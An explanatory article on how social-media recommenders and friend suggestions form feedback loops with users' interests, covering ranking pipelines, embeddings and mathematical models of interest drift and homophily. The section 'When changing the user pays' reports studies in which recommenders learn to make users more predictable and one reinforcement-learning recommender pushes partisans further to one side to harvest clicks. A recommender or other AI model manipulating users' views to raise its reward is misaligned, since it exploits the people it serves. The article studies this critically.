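# Recommender feedback loops in social networks: how content ranking and friend suggestions can reshape users' interests

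## How a social feed learns from its users, and where the loop lies

A social feed is the scrolling list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or LinkedIn assembles for each user. Software called a recommender system chooses which posts, videos, accounts or groups the user sees, and in what order. It bases these choices on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement changes what the feed shows, and if what the feed shows changes the user, they will engage differently next time, creating a feedback loop.

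Critics of social media have long feared that such loops narrow people's tastes, harden their politics and sort them into groups with little in common. This fear combines three claims: that a feed narrows, that a person's interests or opinions change, and that the recommender caused the change. People often treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the other two, so it helps to start with how the recommender works.

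### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

Facebook is a convenient example because its owner, Meta, publishes short descriptions of its recommenders. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, the system first collects posts from a user's friends, the groups they have joined and the Pages they follow (a Page is the public profile of a business, celebrity or news outlet), leaving out posts flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500 posts. Heavier models predict whether the user would scroll past each one, open it full screen or click through to another website. The system uses these predictions to calculate a relevance score for each post, then sorts the posts by score, with some adjustment so that several videos do not appear in a row. Ordering candidate posts by a predicted score for each user is called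 content ranking.

The pool is far larger when the system can also draw on strangers' posts. According to Meta's *SilverTorch* (2026), the first stage, retrieval, narrows millions of items to thousands in under 100 milliseconds. Instagram's Explore page follows retrieval with two stages of ranking and a final reranking, according to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023). The system needs several stages because an accurate model is too slow to run on everything. As a result, a post dropped by the faster first stage never reaches the accurate model. In a post that Enggist republished, Meta's engineers describe having this problem with videos that a user's close friends had liked, and adding a retrieval step just for those videos.

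Turning many predictions into one score takes a formula, and the usual one is a weighted sum. When Twitter published its code in 2023, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, explained how a model estimated the likelihood of each action a user might take on a tweet. In outline:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(retweet) + …

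P is the predicted probability and each w is a weight that people at the company choose. A heavy weight on replies will favour posts that provoke replies, whatever readers think of them. Ranking can use survey answers as well as clicks. According to Meta's *Ranking and Content*, the company asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts they will find worthwhile.

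A social feed learns from its users at two speeds. The faster way uses counts of a user's recent actions. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which covers posts from strangers, lists one such count among the inputs for predicting a like: the number of likes the user gave to posts on that topic in the last 30 days. A new like can therefore change the next prediction without any change to the model. More slowly, engineers retrain the models on new records of how users responded to what they saw. These records contain no reactions to posts that users were never shown. The standard remedy is exploration, which means showing users some items they may or may not like, in order to learn from their reactions or to add variety.

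### Users and posts as lists of numbers

Retrieval is fast because the system has turned each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, beforehand. It also has an embedding for the user. Chopra's *How Does Instagram Decide What Reels to Show You?* explains the common two-tower model, in which one neural network produces the user's embedding, a second produces the post's, and simple arithmetic compares the two.

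Ruth, an invented user, has a list with three entries: running 0.2, cooking 0.7 and comedy 0.4. The feed scores a video by multiplying each of her numbers by the video's number for the same entry and adding up the results.

| Video | Running | Cooking | Comedy | Match with Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta recipe | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen sketch | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Marathon diary | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

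The marathon diary gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22, and comes last.

Real lists are much longer, and their entries have no labels. Training sets the numbers to whatever values best predict behaviour, so Ruth's 0.2 summarises her record and may be a poor measure of how much she likes running. A feed can also use data other than clicks. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that LinkedIn uses a language model to summarise each member's profile and posting history. LinkedIn then uses the summary to match the member with posts from people they do not follow, by topic, job title, industry, seniority and similar attributes.

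### Serving by friendship and serving by interest

A platform can fill a feed with posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow, or from everyone else. If the posts come from followed accounts, the software only decides their order. A chronological feed doesn't need predictions even for that, because it shows posts from followed accounts only, newest first. Facebook still offers one behind a "Following" button. If the posts come from everyone else, the software selects them from public content at large, based on the user's behaviour. For posts from strangers, Meta predicts, among other things, how long the user will look at the post, whether they will share it or take a screenshot of it, and whether they will click the "X" to dismiss it.

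TikTok built its business on the second method. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that users spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok on its For You page, which an algorithm assembles from their interests rather than their friendships. Many platforms now combine the two methods. LinkedIn draws candidate posts from members' network activity, trending posts and two-tower matching with people outside the member's network, according to its engineers' paper *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025). X uses a single model to rank posts from followed accounts together with posts that machine-learned retrieval finds elsewhere, according to the notes attached to its May 2026 code release.

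Facebook's feed has shifted from friends' posts toward recommended ones. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 36.6% of views in the US Feed were of recommended posts from sources the viewer wasn't connected to. Friends supplied 20.2%, groups 14.6% and other followed accounts 14.8%; the rest came from sources such as events, and from logging discrepancies. Five years earlier, according to Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), friends and family accounted for 57% of the posts people saw. The Cryptonomist put recommendations at 10.7% of views in the last quarter of 2021.

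The comparison is rough. Meta warns in the companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report* that its methods change and that historical comparisons may be imperfect, and the recommended share fell between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 39.0%. Counting views also hides how long people look at each post. A post counts as viewed once it has covered half the screen for a quarter of a second, so a glance counts as much as a minute of video. Friends' content makes up an even smaller share when measured by time. The District Court found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at friends' content.

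Friend suggestion, in which a platform proposes people or accounts to befriend or follow, connects the two methods. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* describes software that gathers profiles, such as friends of friends and members of the user's groups, and ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with each. The ranking is based partly on predictions of whether the user will send a request and whether the other person will accept it. These candidates will tend to resemble the user because of homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Suggestions can also follow interests. Meta's *Facebook Pages You May Like AI system* draws on Pages that friends follow and on topics the user has recently engaged with. Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* includes the number of mutual friends among its inputs, and one of its predictions is whether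 the user will follow an account and then see something from it.

An accepted suggestion has a lasting effect because everything the newly connected account posts then counts as connected content. Half of Facebook views come from friends, groups and followed accounts, but some of those connections began as suggestions, so that half doesn't reliably show what people would have seen without a recommender.

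### What is engaged with, what is shown, what is thought

So far the user's mind has hardly entered the account. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, put it at the centre. They describe the loop with three variables, which they name what is engaged with, what is shown and what is thought, and with three causal links between them:

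1. What a user engages with affects what the feed shows.
2. What the feed shows affects what the user thinks, a word that here covers beliefs, preferences and emotions.
3. What the user thinks affects what they engage with next.

The third link concerns selective exposure, the tendency to choose material that fits one's existing views. If all three links hold and act in the same direction, each pass through the loop makes the user a little more selective.

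The algorithm controls only the first of the loop's three links. The other two, as Stray and colleagues point out, depend on human psychology and many social factors, and changing the code cannot easily affect them. That limits what a platform can be blamed for, though perhaps less than it seems, because breaking any one link stops the cycle and the platform controls one. Creators also make more of whatever the ranking rewards, which changes the pool of content from which the next feed is drawn.

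On the evidence available in 2023, Stray and colleagues judged that each link probably exists in some form, though its effects may be small, inconsistent and dependent on context. The first link is close to a design requirement. Most research on the second concerned advertising and traditional media, and it found that political advertisements had little effect on voters and that long hours of Fox News had a modest one. Such average results are compatible with large effects on a few people, or with slow effects that build up over years. The third link looked weaker than popular accounts suggest. People seek out agreeable material more than they avoid disagreeable material, and strong partisans seem to engage with the other side's content more than moderates do. Nobody had measured all three links consistently enough to establish a complete loop.

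Even a complete loop would eventually settle. People have limited time and other sources of information, including their families, and many recommenders include a step that enforces some variety. Formal models of drift try to determine how far a person's tastes have moved by the time the loop settles.

A shorter loop can also run without the second link. Users can engage only with what they are shown, and they click more on items near the top. A recommender that shows more running videos will therefore record more running views, even from someone whose taste has not changed, and may respond by showing still more. Meta lists a post's position in the feed among the inputs to its prediction of whether a user will scroll past, which gives the model some way to separate the post's appeal from the effect of its position. The shorter loop matters for research because it produces a rise in engagement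 very similar to the one a real change in interests would produce.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

Public debate mostly uses older terms. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what the system shows a user. An echo chamber is the reinforcement of a user's interests or views by repeated exposure to similar material, so it requires an effect on the person and not only on the feed. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that grows more extreme as the user follows it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the use of "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011. "Rabbit hole" has been a metaphor for wandering investigations online since at least the mid-1990s. The worry is older than all three terms. In the mid-twentieth century, the media researcher Joseph Klapper described mass communication as an "agent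 of reinforcement".

Researchers define "filter bubble" in substantially different ways, as a collection of definitions by Stray and colleagues shows. Pariser described it as "a unique universe of information for each of us". Leysen and co-authors, in 2022, required the diversity of a user's recommendations to fall over time. Bruns, in 2019, meant a group of people who prefer to communicate with one another and exclude outsiders, which can happen without an algorithm. A platform could give every user a unique feed, as Pariser feared, and still not meet Leysen's definition if each feed grew more varied over time.

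The measurements differ in the same way. One team recorded the share of a person's news visits that went to sites of the opposite political slant, while another took the average slant of the videos that YouTube recommended. If a feed changes from all centrist videos to an even mix of left and right, its average slant stays the same but it becomes much more varied. Two studies of that feed could report opposite results and both be correct, which is why findings about "filter bubbles" often cannot be compared or combined.

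### Ruth watches some running videos

Ruth, whose numbers are in the table above, provides an example of one turn of the loop, or at least the part of it that a platform can observe. On Monday evening she watches three running videos to the end. The system raises her running number from 0.2 to 0.6, which raises the marathon diary's match with her from 0.22 to 0.58, above the kitchen sketch's 0.53. On Tuesday three of the first ten items in her feed are about running, up from one, and she watches two of them.

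On Wednesday the app suggests a running coach's account because she has recently engaged with running content and two of her friends follow the coach. She follows the account. The coach's posts now reach her as connected content, alongside recommended videos from strangers, and she watches several. Her running number rises to 0.8, and the marathon diary scores 0.76, overtaking the pasta recipe at 0.67. By the weekend, half of her first ten items are about running.

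One possibility is that the platform's estimate has improved and Ruth's interest hasn't changed. She ran at school and has always liked the sport. Her interest was 0.8 all along, and the estimate of 0.2 was wrong because the platform had little data about her.

Ruth's feed has narrowed in any case if five running videos replaced a mixture of other things. Anyone can check this by counting topics, but the count doesn't show whether her interests have changed. A better guess about her interests doesn't always narrow the feed, either. If her first ten items had all been recipes, the running videos would have widened it.

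Or her interest may have changed. On Monday she was idly curious about running, and a month later she would pick up a running magazine in a shop. This is interest drift, a change over time in what a user likes, as distinct from the system's estimate of it. If her existing likes and dislikes had both grown stronger, the drift would be preference amplification. Even then, the feed might not be the cause. Perhaps her sister signed up for a marathon that week, which would explain both the new interest and the videos she watched on Monday.

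The platform's log looks much the same in all these cases, with more running videos shown and more watched. Surveying users helps with part of the problem. Meta surveys viewers of Reels, its short videos, and trains a separate model on the answers to estimate how likely a video is to satisfy a viewer's interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*. Such a survey can reveal when Ruth watched a video to the end but did not care for it. But if she were surveyed only after her feed had filled with running, she would give the same answer whether she had always liked the sport or had come to like it that month.

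## Mathematical models of one user and one recommender

We cannot tell from a platform's log whether Ruth's interest in running grew or the recommender only discovered an interest she already had. A mathematical model makes the two distinguishable because the modeller represents her interest as a number, separate from the recommender's estimate of it, and chooses the rule for how her interest changes. The modeller can then work out whether her interest grows without limit, how fast it grows, and which recommenders speed up that growth, but not which rule real people follow.

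### Interest that feeds on clicks

Much later work builds on a model that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues set out in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). The user has an interest μ(a) in each item a, where an item may be a single video or a whole category such as running. Interest can be any number, positive or negative, and zero means indifference. When the recommender shows the item, the user clicks with probability

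P(click) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

which is 50% at μ = 0, 55% at μ = 0.2 and 88% at μ = 2. After a click, interest in that item rises by a small amount δ. After a showing without a click, it falls by δ. Each item has its own δ, and items the recommender leaves out stay where they are.

The average effect of one showing is δ times the chance of a click, minus δ times the chance of no click. This simplifies to

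expected change = δ × tanh(μ/2)

where tanh is a function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. Suppose that Ruth's true interest in running is 0.2 and that δ is 0.01. She clicks on 55% of the running videos she sees and skips 45%, so each showing adds about 0.001 on average. Once her interest has reached 2, each showing adds about 0.0076. Growth speeds up as it goes, towards a ceiling of 0.01 per showing. Along the average path, Ruth needs about 490 showings to get from 0.2 to 2, and only about 225 more to get from 2 to 4.

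Luck matters early on because skipping several videos in a row could take Ruth's interest below zero, where she clicks less than half the time and each further showing tends to lower it more. If the running videos keep coming, under this rule she has about a 2% chance of developing an ever-growing dislike of running. If she had started at 0.05, the chance would be about 31%.

Jiang and colleagues call this kind of runaway "degeneracy" and distinguish a weak and a strong form. They measure how far the user's interests have moved from where they started as ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each item. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later shrinks again. They are strongly degenerate if, for any given limit, the distance eventually stays above it. Weak degeneracy requires only some chance of moving up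 from any point above a threshold and some chance of moving down from any point below it. For strong degeneracy, Jiang and colleagues also require that single steps have a maximum size and that the average push at the extremes points outward and does not fade. The click rule with a positive δ meets all these conditions.

When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, as it might for someone who has had enough of a topic. The same formula then pulls interest back towards zero, lowering it by 0.001 per showing from 0.2 and raising it by 0.001 per showing from −0.2. Interest eventually stays mostly within 0.2 of zero. Given unlimited time, it would still pass any limit on extremely rare occasions, so it counts as weakly degenerate, a label that implies little about how interest usually behaves.

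In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues draw δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, and they state that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. This is true only for items with a positive δ that the recommender never stops showing. Roughly half the items have a negative δ, and for those the rule counteracts changes in interest.

### Five recommenders and one user

Jiang and colleagues simulated one user whose interests in 100 items started spread between −1 and 1. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed the user five items. The researchers compared five ways of choosing those items and averaged the speed of drift over 30 runs.

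| Recommender | How it chooses five items | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Largest δ | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | Highest true interest | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record, then takes the highest | Third |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items never shown before, then the best click rates plus a bonus for items with few showings | Fourth |
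| Random | By chance | Slowest |

Under every recommender except Random, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five, those reinforced most by being shown. The differences in speed come largely from how often each recommender repeats items. Random shows each item about 250 times in 5,000 steps, enough to raise an interest of 0.2 to about 0.7 when δ is 0.01. Showing the item at every step would raise it to about 47.

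Neither oracle could exist in practice, since the Oracle requires knowledge of the user's true interests and the Optimal Oracle requires knowledge of how those interests will change. Jiang and colleagues argue that the Optimal Oracle maximises both long-run clicks and drift, because the items with the largest δ are the ones that the user soon comes to click on every time. That reasoning works for items the user likes at the outset. If an item has a large δ but a starting interest of −0.5, the user's interest in it falls and the clicks stop. In the simulation the Optimal Oracle drove some interests down as well as others up, so it can't have collected the most clicks possible. A recommender designed to maximise clicks would drop the items that were losing the user's interest and keep the ones that were gaining it. With that correction the argument holds. If interest raises clicks and showings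 raise interest, a system that plans far enough ahead gets more clicks by showing people what will grow on them than by showing them what they like now.

### Exploration and fresh items

Random exploration slows the drift because it spreads the showings over more items. It doesn't necessarily stop the drift, since every item in a fixed pool is still shown repeatedly, and interests eventually drift even under Random. A little exploration can even speed up the drift. When Jiang and colleagues added slight noise to the Oracle's choices, interests drifted faster because the noise occasionally surfaced items with a larger δ from outside the original top five. Interest in those items then grew until they dominated. Increasing the noise further slowed the drift.

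Enlarging a fixed pool slowed the drift in the user's interests under Random, Thompson sampling and UCB, which had more items to get through, but sped it up under both oracles, which had more extreme items to choose from. A pool that keeps growing can stop the drift altogether. The recommender fills five places at every step, so if the number of items grows more slowly than the number of steps, it must show at least one item endlessly. If the pool grows in proportion to the number of steps, the recommender can limit how many times it shows any item. Over 10,000 steps, drift stopped under Random even when the pool grew only with the square root of time, and it very nearly stopped under UCB. Thompson sampling needed proportional growth. Drift continued under both oracles at every growth rate tested, because new items help only if the recommender shows them.

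Whether a social platform meets the condition depends on whether users' interests are in individual posts or in topics. New posts arrive all the time, but if each new marathon video adds to the same interest in running, the relevant pool is the pool of topics, which grows slowly.

Exploration has a similar effect in a more recent model, from *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025). The recommender treats tastes as fixed, as many real ones do, but the simulated users' tastes shift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, it still learned what the users liked. Versions that stuck more closely to what had already worked could polarise the users' preferences. Neither this recommender nor Thompson sampling and UCB in the earlier model is designed to change users. Preferences can drift simply because a recommender repeats its successes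 and users respond to repetition.

### When changing the user pays

With some objectives, a recommender can also benefit from changing its users' interests. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. It can make them more predictable by altering their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. A learner that maximizes only the score of its current recommendation has no incentive to do this, because the benefit comes after that recommendation has been scored.

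Krueger and colleagues found that an ordinary change in the training method can bring the incentive back. In population-based training, several learners train in parallel, and a program periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to make its users easier to predict will score well and get copied, even though nobody has changed the goal. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests than recommenders trained without it. The simulated users were built to drift, so the experiment tests the training method and provides no evidence about real readers. The researchers also tried rotating the learners among separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own past influence. This worked in very simple test problems but failed in the simulated news service.

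Reinforcement learning trains software to maximise total reward over a sequence of choices, so training takes account of how each choice affects later rewards. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes how this could matter for recommenders. A recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, which affect later clicks, which count as reward. Tampering is "learnable" if pushing the user's opinions in some direction raises the total reward. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by switching off the effect of recommendations on opinions.

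Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated software that offered 30 political articles in a row to one of five users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Drawing on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened some people's own, they had each article from the other side increase a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

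The software learned to exploit this weakness. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half it collected the clicks that this shift made more likely. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to shift the centrist user, so it showed that user centrist articles.

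The manipulative strategy collected about as many clicks as a crude alternative that showed random articles for the first third of the time and then stayed with the best-performing source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy when a harmless one would have done about as well. The result also gives reason to doubt that a platform would lose much by ruling out such strategies, if it could identify them. Kasirzadeh and Evans see no quick fix, though they point to early work on estimating how far a recommender shifts preferences.

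Most commercial systems optimize over a shorter horizon. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train a model to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then show the items that score highest. The same paper describes work at Spotify on recommendations for listening that unfolds over months, including a "stickiness" model that forecasts how strong a habit the user will form with a given item. The designers expect this habit to make listeners more satisfied, and they may well be right, but a habit is still a change in the user, and the objective is the long-horizon kind that the theory addresses.

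### Scores, steepness and sensitivity

In Jiang's model, Ruth's reaction to one running video has no effect on the next, unless the two count as a single item. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) objected that this omits the central idea of modern recommenders, generalising from one item to similar ones. Their model scores each item as in Ruth's table, with the score s = u·x measuring the match between the user's list of numbers, u, and the item's list, x.

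The recommender then picks an item at random, with the odds weighted by score:

P(show x) = e^(βs) / (sum of e^(βs) over all items)

This is the softmax function, and β sets its steepness. With Ruth's opening scores and β = 0.5, the recommender would show the pasta recipe 37% of the time, the kitchen sketch 34% and the marathon diary 29%. With β = 2, the split is 46%, 35% and 19%, and with a very large β, the recommender would show the pasta recipe almost every time.

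The software predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the same curve as before. The user's real probability differs from the prediction:

real probability = σ(s) + γ × m × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence, and m is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift function r is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the others. It peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then falls toward zero, on the assumption that people with firm opinions hardly change them. If Ruth's γ is 0.5, the software predicts a 66% chance that she likes the pasta recipe, while the actual chance is 83%. For an item with the opposite score, −0.67, the prediction is 34% and the actual chance is 17%.

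The software therefore keeps finding that users like the good items more than it expected and the bad ones less. It corrects u after each round, and on average the correction is

new u = u + sum over items of c × (u·x) × x

where every c is a positive number. Kalimeris and colleagues prove from this that u gets longer at every step. A short way to see it is to take the match between the new list and the old one, which comes to |u|² plus a sum of terms c × (u·x)². None of those terms can be negative, and at least one is positive so long as the items vary enough to cover every feature. The new list must then be longer than the old. The only point of rest is u = 0, a user for whom the software predicts a 50% chance of liking everything, and a user who starts anywhere else never settles there.

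The result depends entirely on the assumption about the user. If Ruth had fixed tastes that some list v described exactly, the estimate would also stop changing at u = v, because the predictions would be right on average and need no correction. In the model, the estimate can never catch up because the user's tastes are always slightly more extreme than it is. Growth also becomes very slow, since the drift function at a score of 3 has fallen to less than a thousandth of its peak. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast preferences diverge.

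The simulations used 100,000 artificial items and, separately, real ratings of films from MovieLens and songs from Yahoo, taking the 50 users with the most ratings from each dataset. The predicted chance of a like moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest, which is preference amplification. The recommender increasingly showed the items that had matched the user best at the start. A larger β made that concentration quicker, and more sensitive users drifted further. The real ratings supplied only the starting positions of users and items. The drift formula generated everything the users did afterwards, so the simulations are not evidence that MovieLens members changed their taste in films.

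One simulation concerned objectionable material. Kalimeris and colleagues made a small share of the items "problematic", between 1% and 0.1% of the total, and gave them high values on every feature. The recommender showed these items more and more often, however rare they were. Before it reached them, it favoured ordinary items that resembled them. These worked as a bridge: the user liked them, the software raised its estimate of the features they shared with the problematic items, and the showings then moved across. On a real platform, the authors suggest, borderline posts could play this part. The simulated users, though, were inclined towards the problematic items from the beginning. The simulation shows how a recommender could find rare material for someone who already leans that way, which is a smaller claim than that it could lead an uninterested person there. (The paper also reports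 a test on Facebook in which the company demoted borderline videos.)

### Restarts, outside choices and leaving

Both models build reinforcement into the user, and the runaway might not survive under other assumptions about the user. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) adds two kinds of randomness to Jiang's rule, using only positive values of δ. The first makes the user's interest vary randomly from moment to moment, with variations that average out to zero. This slows the drift but does not stop it, because the reinforcement remains.

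The second kind is a restart. With some small probability q at each step, the user loses interest and returns to their starting level, perhaps because they have had enough or something else has come up. This limits the drift. Restarts are 1/q steps apart on average, and interest can grow by at most δ per step, so with complete restarts the expected gain stays below δ × (1/q − 1). If the average δ is 0.005 and a restart happens once in a hundred steps, the limit is about 0.5. Partial restarts, in which the user keeps some of the acquired interest, raise this limit but don't remove it. The limit held in simulations for all four recommenders that Khritankov and Pilkevich tried.

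Whether interests run away therefore depends on how often people drop them. Khritankov and Pilkevich say that this rate would have to be estimated from real behaviour, but suitable records are scarce. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants can keep up with users' changing preferences, includes data on how 160 people's preferences changed around planned life events over 13 weeks, and suggests using the data to test models of preference change.

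These models hardly account for boredom. A negative δ in Jiang's model comes closest, and the model by Kalimeris and colleagues has no equivalent. The models also omit the limit that time places on real interests. Jiang's user considers each of the five items separately and can click on all of them at every step, indefinitely, so a growing interest in running takes nothing away from an interest in cooking.

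In these models, everything that reaches the simulated user comes through the recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting users sometimes choose for themselves from items they already know about. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) studies users who adjust their clicking to limit the recommender's influence on their opinions. One policy is to click less and less, which returns the user's opinion to its starting point but effectively means giving up the platform. A more moderate policy keeps the opinion within a chosen distance of that point while the user continues to click at a reduced rate.

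Users can also leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models users whose tastes never change but who become more or less likely to show up depending on how well the recommender serves them. The idea came from a commercial music service, where the study found that departures correlated strongly with how well recommendations matched users' preferences. Departures can look like changes in users' interests. If people who dislike running leave an app full of running videos, the average remaining user likes running more than the average user did before, even though nobody's interests have changed.

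### Opinions with an anchor

Interests in these models have no natural limit. Opinions on a single issue are easier to bound, and Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, tie them to a starting point as well. Their user has an opinion between −1 and 1 and reads news that is either wholly for (+1) or wholly against (−1). After each article,

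next opinion = a × initial opinion + b × current opinion + c × article

where the three weights add up to 1. The initial opinion keeps its pull for ever, so nothing can run away. The chance of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × article, which is higher when the two agree. The recommender tracks which side has had the better click rate and shows that side most of the time, say 95%, with the other side making up the rest.

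In the model by Rossi and colleagues, every headline affects the user, whether or not the user clicks on it. This seemingly odd assumption ensures that the user takes in both sides equally, so any imbalance in the final opinion must come from what the recommender showed.

With weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15 and an initial opinion of 0.3, an even mixture of articles would bring the user to 0.15 on average, milder than at the start. If the recommender settles on favourable articles, the opinion averages 0.6 in the long run. If a few early clicks happen to favour the other side and it settles on unfavourable articles, the average is −0.3, turning a mild supporter into a mild opponent. With these weights, anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9 could end up on either side. Putting more weight on the initial opinion narrows that range. In most of the simulations, across many weights and starting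 points, opinions became more extreme than they began but still settled at a definite level.

In the model's favourable case, the recommender gets clicks on 77% of articles, against 50% for the even mixture, and moves the user's opinion by 0.45 relative to that mixture. More randomness reduces both the clicks and the shift in opinion, along a curve that depends only on the user. Halving the shift would cut the gain in clicks by more than two-thirds, from 27 percentage points to about 8. Rossi and colleagues caution that their model has a single user with no friends, whose opinion responds only to the recommendations.

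The choice between two extreme positions matters a great deal. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) kept the anchored opinion but changed much of the rest of the model to resemble TikTok. They simulated 500 users, who can like, dislike or ignore a video and who watch it for longer when it matches their opinion. The longer they watch, the more the video shifts their opinion. The recommender uses each person's likes and watch time, and also favours videos that are popular with all users. The available videos can take any number of positions, evenly spaced from −1 to 1.

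With only two positions, the users polarised sharply, as in the earlier model. With three to nine positions, polarisation fell because one video, usually a neutral one, went viral and drew opinions towards it. With eleven or more, most users found something near their own view and their opinions changed little. These results come from a moderately steep recommender that gave popularity and personal history equal weight. When Davidson and Ye offered 21 positions and made the recommender much steeper, a population that began near the middle became about 34% more spread out. Giving personal history more weight than popularity also increased polarisation.

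The calming effect of neutral videos comes partly from the watch-time formula. Everyone watches exactly half of a neutral video, so a committed partisan is as open to it as a moderate. Because the initial opinion has a weight of only 10%, a user who keeps seeing only neutral videos ends up with an opinion about 18% as strong as it was at the start. Davidson and Ye list the treatment of neutral content among the model's limitations. If the formula had partisans scroll past neutral videos, their opinions would stay much closer to where they began.

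## Models of many connected users

The models of a single user leave out other users. On a social network, friend suggestions create a second feedback loop. The platform suggests people who resemble Ruth, she connects with some of them, and their posts enter her feed. If those posts shift her interests, the platform bases its next suggestions on her new interests.

A new friendship lets Ruth and her friend influence each other, because each sees the other's posts in their feed. A model of this loop has to track the whole network as friendships and opinions change together.

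Such a network can become segregated, meaning that most ties are within groups of similar people. It can also become polarised, meaning that opinions form opposed camps, and either can happen without the other.

### Two groups and a friend of a friend

Suppose a network consists of two equal groups, runners and cyclists, and two-thirds of each user's ties are within their own group. The simplest friend suggestion is a random friend of a friend. Ruth, a runner, has a 2/3 chance of picking a runner from among her friends, and that runner's friend has a 2/3 chance of being a runner too. The path can also go through a cyclist and back to a runner, with a chance of 1/3 × 1/3. In total,

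P(same group) = (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

A stranger picked at random from the whole network would be a runner 50% of the time. The friend-of-friend rule suggests a runner 56% of the time, so it favours Ruth's own group. But 67% of her current friends are runners, so if users accept all suggestions equally often, the new ties will be more mixed than the old ones.

Users may well prefer people from their own group. If they accept same-group suggestions at three times the rate of others, the same-group share of new ties is (3 × 5)/(3 × 5 + 4), or 79%. The table compares this case with a random suggestion and with a recommender that ranks people by similarity and so draws nine in ten suggestions from the user's own group.

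| Suggestion | Same-group share of new ties, equal acceptance | Same-group share, three-to-one acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Random stranger | 50% | 75% |
| Random friend of a friend | 56% | 79% |
| Ranked by similarity | 90% | 96% |

Similarity ranking and users' own preference matter more than the friend-of-friend rule alone. That rule adds only four to six percentage points to what random suggestions would produce. Users' preference adds 23 points to the friend-of-friend figure, and similarity ranking adds 34 points even when users have no preference.

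The sum ignores clustering, the tendency of a person's friends to know one another. In a tightly clustered network, many of a person's friends of friends are already that person's friends, and the rest are not a random sample.

*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) contains the same calculation. Triadic closure means that friends of friends become friends. Users in the model belong to two fixed groups, find new contacts either at random or through friends, and drop an old tie for each new one. If users have no preference for their own group, friend-of-friend ties cannot maintain the existing level of homophily unless the groups start out completely separate. When users do prefer their own group, these ties amplify homophily, because each same-group tie makes the next same-group suggestion more likely.

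In the example, if users replaced all their ties in each round and kept the three-to-one preference, the same-group share would rise from 67% to 79%, then 86%, then 90%, and eventually reach 100%. If one suggestion in ten were a random stranger, the share would level off at about 95%.

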